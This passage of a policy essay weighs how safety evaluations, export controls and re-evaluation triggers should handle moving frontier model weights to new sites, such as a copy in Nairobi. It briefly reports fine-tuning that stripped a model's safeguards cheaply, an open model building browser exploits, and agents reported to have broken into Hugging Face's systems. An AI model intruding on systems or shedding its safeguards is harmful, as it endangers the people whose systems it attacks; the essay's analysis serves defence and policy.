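People who test models are rarely good at investigating companies. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military, but American export law did not restrict the subsidiaries' access to AI. If OpenAI and Google struggle to decide which customers are acceptable, a small team of evaluators is unlikely to do better. A government can demand ownership records, consult its intelligence agencies and prosecute people who lie to it.

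Governments' own methods also need improvement. The Atlantic Council compares AI with spyware, whose makers set up subsidiaries abroad when one country tightened its rules. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council would therefore keep export controls but extend them beyond lists of countries and companies. It wants sellers to find out who ultimately owns each reseller and business customer, and officials to track the people who run restricted companies. Khawam, who thinks export controls can work at the right chokepoints, also supports part of the case for a separate review. Neither says that safety evaluators should ignore movement.

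Keeping the movement review separate would also protect the safety evaluations. If a developer could lose a foreign contract over a bad result, it would have a reason to show testers less. A government would have a reason to pressure its own testers if a bad result could keep a foreign competitor out of a market.

Some people already suspect that governments mix security with commerce in AI policy. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected the Trump administration to put Chinese companies on a trade blacklist to protect investment in American frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) complains that Washington used its strongest trade and sanctions tools over fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips, which had little to do with open weights. When the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos while the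 European Union was pressing for it, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, wondered whether the motive was security or annoyance with the Europeans. These suspicions about trade policy are not evidence that anyone has distorted a safety finding, but they suggest that foreign governments might suspect a commercial motive behind a finding that helped to block a sale.

But a complete separation would leave export officials without the best evidence about what a model can do. Cody (2026) points out in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the June order against Anthropic did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had found that GPT-5.5 could complete the same 32-step simulated attack as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, though less often. The comparison isn't exact, because the order covered Anthropic models newer than Mythos Preview. Still, if the Commerce Department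 had needed to cite published test results, it would have had to explain why it restricted one company and not the other. Officials can use evaluators' findings without involving evaluators in decisions about customers.

### The case for re-evaluation triggers

Since many transfers happen after a model's release and few of them change what it can do, it would make sense to leave the original tests alone, agree in advance which events could undermine the conclusions, and check only the affected parts when one of those events is about to happen. A list for weights might look like this:

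| Event | What to check again | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's staff gain access to the machines | Security of the site and the risk from insiders | Capability scores |
| A customer receives its own copy | Monitoring, and how dangerous the customer could make the model by retraining it | Capability scores of the unmodified model |
| Another company buys the holder | The new owner, and which governments can make demands of it | Physical security, if the site and staff stay the same |
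| The model gets much more compute or new tools | Capability scores | Checks on the holder |

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists a similar safeguard, which is to repeat alignment tests after someone modifies a model. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse when an important assumption fails, and the EU's Code of Practice requires a new assessment when something seriously undermines the old one. None of the three names a transfer to a new site or holder as a reason to evaluate again. China's rules come closer, but they apply only to outgoing data.

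A trigger works only if somebody reports the event, and a developer in a hurry to close a deal may be tempted to decide that its transfer isn't on the list of triggers. It is safer for the list to name changes that outsiders can recognise, such as a new company holding the keys. Gomes criticises European rules for focusing mainly on large modifications, and a list limited to big transfers or expensive retraining would likewise miss the cheap removal of safeguards.

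### Do findings carry over from one site to another?

Some findings from a safety evaluation remain valid wherever the model's weights go, and others don't. If all of them remained valid, evaluators would have nothing to add when weights moved, and the case for a separate review would be strongest. The case for widening every evaluation to cover movement would be strongest if hardly any did.

If a model's weights move from California to Nairobi, its capability scores still apply, and so do tests of its trained refusals until someone retrains it. Evidence about monitoring applies only if the developer still runs the monitoring, and evidence about the security of the building in California no longer applies.

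If the developer tested its filters mostly with requests in English, they might miss more of the harmful requests that Kenyan users write in Swahili. The filters would be the same, but there would be weaker evidence that they work for these users. The developer would have the same problem if it served them from California, so the cause is the new customers, not the new data center.

Wang and colleagues would expect such difficulties. Someone who tests a system for credit scoring knows what information it will receive and what counts as a correct answer. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators write sample tasks that often differ from what people do with it. This mismatch matters a good deal for everyday harms such as poor medical advice, which depend on local conditions, but less for tests of hacking or weapons expertise, because criminals in different countries want much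 the same help.

Better hardware could make more findings portable. Gomes proposes tying the most capable models to specific machines that can prove what they are running, so that a copy wouldn't work elsewhere. But most of the necessary features would come with new chips, and older chips will stay in use for years. One prototype Gomes cites moved protected programs with up to 16 kilobytes of data between machines. That is enough for a set of encryption keys but less than a hundred-millionth the size of a two-trillion-parameter model.

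### Would a wider scope weaken the core tests?

Checking movement would take time away from testing the model if the same team had to do both without extra time. Suppose, for illustration, that a team has 100 working days to evaluate a model and that inspecting one data centre takes six. Inspecting five would take 30 days, leaving 70 to test whether the model can help someone build a weapon. Evaluators who get less than a week with a model could hardly spare a day.

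Dividing the work among specialists would let the testers keep their 100 days, but the total work would still increase with each site. Triggers would limit the added work because a transfer to a sixth site would require six days of inspection but no new capability tests.

Wang and colleagues' warning about shallow rules also applies to a wider assessment. If a form asked about every site, dataset and rented chip, people could write a reassuring sentence about each without really examining any of them. A short list of triggers is less likely to encourage this, because people would respond to it only when something had changed. But it could still become a formality if nobody ever refused a transfer.

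Diluting the tests is a different danger from politicising them. A team with plenty of time to test a model might still feel pressure over the result if a licence depended on it. More staff wouldn't relieve that pressure, but it would help if the evaluators published their methods and their findings on capability before any official knew which customer the developer had in mind.

### Does restriction buy useful time?

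These checks are worthwhile only if closed models stay well ahead of models that anyone can download. Two recent estimates of that lead differ considerably.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March with a score of 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April with 162. By October, the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, advise caution because some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

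Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that open models were about three months behind closed ones in general ability on 3 December. He compared the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to score at least as well, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

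The two estimates probably differ mainly because they measure different things. Open models have come closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. When Kimi K3 came out in the summer, Raschka's method put it 95 days behind, but UK AISI and CAISI found it well below the best models at cyberattacks. Epoch AI's index of general ability also gives a shorter gap, averaging four months in the first part of 2026, than its index for cybersecurity.

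The estimates also compare different models at different times. Epoch AI made its October estimate before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the estimate does not include that model. The gap also grows every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release and 93 days behind a month later.

How far open models lag depends on the type of test, even within cybersecurity. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open model was about four months behind on short, specific tasks but nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. In 2025 it had measured gaps of six to ten months, so the lead seems to be shrinking. AISI tested only cybersecurity, so its results can't show how long a lead in biology would last.

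These figures give a rough idea of what a thief would gain by stealing the Nairobi copy. The developer wants to send the weights three months after the model's release. If open models stay six to seven months behind at hacking, a thief who stole the copy on arrival would be three to four months ahead of anyone who waited for a free download. The thief would have no lead in general ability, where the gap is three months. So the review matters most for new models and for the abilities in which open models lag furthest. An unreleased model needs the most protection, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score privately before they released anything.

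A delay of three or four months only postpones attacks unless defenders use the time well. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. An Epoch AI experiment shows why preparation is needed. GLM-5.3 used repairs that Firefox's developers had made but not yet delivered to users to identify the underlying flaws, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A software company that expects stronger open models in the spring could use the winter to find ways to deliver its repairs faster.

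Uren argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that the time for restriction has already passed. The measured gaps suggest that he is right about the direction but somewhat early. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He uses this to argue that countries shouldn't give up safety rules for a lead that will soon disappear. The same figures are also evidence against expecting controls on weights to protect a lead for years.

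Cody goes further and argues that control is impossible, because a model is a file and not a physical object like a chip. His comparison with encryption is unconvincing. The American government failed to contain encryption in the 1990s largely because the mathematics was already public, whereas the weights of a closed model are still secret and the developer can decide how many copies to make.

### Openness

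Gomes argues that restrictions on open models can make people less safe. If a government blocks access without offering an alternative, he says, users will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools their employers have forbidden, and nobody will be able to see what they are doing. He cites a survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools, and an American case against a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of chips. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion does more harm than the restrictions prevent.

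He also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In an earlier experiment, researchers used OpenAI's own service for adapting models to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

Open models also have clear benefits. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August stresses that people can inspect them, adapt them and run them on their own machines. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

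One reply is that a company can close a faulty adaptation service but can't recall published weights. Another comes from SaferAI's Papadatos, who told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week. Gomes himself supports safety checks, including evaluations before release, but objects to restriction without an alternative. A review that let most transfers go ahead under stated conditions would answer much of that objection, whereas a licensing system that refused most of them would not.

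### Free speech

In the United States, a rule that requires permission before a developer shares its weights could conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections anyway. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Constitution protects what a model writes, because people have a right to receive information. He argues that it also protects a developer's choices about training data and safeguards, which he compares to an editor's. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, says the June order worked as a licensing system for expression and criticises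 the government for not explaining the threat or its legal authority.

Vagle's position suggests building in the protections now, without waiting for a court to settle the legal status of weights. American courts already expect officials who license films or parades to apply clear standards, decide quickly, justify any refusal and let the applicant go to court. An export licence for weights could meet the same conditions. The June letter, which the government did not publish and which cited no public standard, would have failed at least the requirement for clear standards.

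The objection is strongest against a licence to publish weights. It is weaker against a review of a secret copy that a developer sends to a partner under contract, since the developer isn't addressing the public. A duty to reassess the risk and record the result would be even easier to defend, because it wouldn't require official permission. Barthold's argument could still be a problem for a regulator that used the review to dictate how a model must answer.

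### Access for poorer countries

Bogaart and colleagues report that countries other than the United States and China have received less than a fifth of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. Gomes argues that most of these countries can't train a frontier model and that open weights are one of their few ways to get AI they can control. Every additional inspection makes it more expensive to send a model to such a country. A developer might avoid the paperwork of sending a model to Nairobi by serving Kenyan customers from Frankfurt, which would leave them as dependent on foreign companies as before.

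One reply is that a rule for frontier models would leave most of this activity alone, because the models Gomes has in mind are mainly smaller ones that run on ordinary servers. Reviewers can also judge the site instead of the country, so that a well-guarded site in Nairobi passes and a careless one in Munich fails. The Diffusion Rule divided countries into groups, which put whole regions at a disadvantage regardless of how good a particular site was.

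The same standards can affect countries differently, because a new data centre in a poor country may not be able to afford the security that an American one already has. Gomes suggests that development banks could pay for trial projects, that smaller countries could pool their experts, and that bodies under the African Union and similar organisations could do the checking themselves. Those ideas would take years to carry out. In the meantime, a developer that wants to expand into Kenya could pay for its partner's security improvements, as it would for its own building.

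### The copy in Nairobi

The partner in the example owns the building and machines and employs the technicians. The developer keeps the administrator accounts, runs the filters and monitoring from California, and gives customers only hosted access. The model, its tools and the compute available for each answer are the same as in the original tests.

With a wider assessment, the developer would revise its whole risk assessment before copying anything. It would add the site and the partner, inspect the building, consider what the technicians could access and what the Kenyan government could legally demand, and test the filters in Swahili. Then it would decide again whether the overall risk was acceptable, without needing to repeat the capability tests.

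If only export control and security law applied, the developer would check whether it needed a licence and whether the partner was on any forbidden list. Under the Atlantic Council's proposals, it would also check who owned the partner. American law would usually not require a licence for an ordinary Kenyan company, unless the developer had received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic. The developer could then make the copy without anyone checking whether the original safety findings still applied.

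With triggers, the developer would check the transfer against its list and find that another company's staff would gain access to the machines. Before sending the weights, it would inspect the site, assess the insiders and confirm that its monitoring worked there. If it had moved the model to a building of its own with the same staff and security, it might only have had to record the new address and check which government could make demands there.

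| | Wider assessment | Separate review | Re-evaluation triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before the copy | Revise the whole risk assessment | Screen the partner; apply for a licence if the law requires one | Redo the parts that the transfer affects |
| Repeat the capability tests? | No | No | No |
| Who can stop the copy? | The developer, or a regulator with power to enforce the assessment | The government, if the transfer needs a licence | The developer, or a regulator with power to enforce the triggers |
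| If another company buys the partner | Revise the assessment when it is next due | Depends on the licence, if there is one | Check the new owner at once |

The triggers would save the developer a lot of work, but only if the first assessment had recorded the assumptions made about sites and holders. Otherwise nobody could tell which findings the copy in Nairobi affected. The triggers also wouldn't reveal that a hostile government owned the partner through two layers of subsidiaries, which export officials are better placed to discover.

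A year later the partner might ask for the encryption keys so that it could adapt the model for local hospitals. The weights would already be in Nairobi and no file would cross a border, so an export official might never hear about the request. But with the keys, the partner could remove the safeguards and switch off the monitoring. Before handing over the keys, the developer would have to test how dangerous the partner could make the model.
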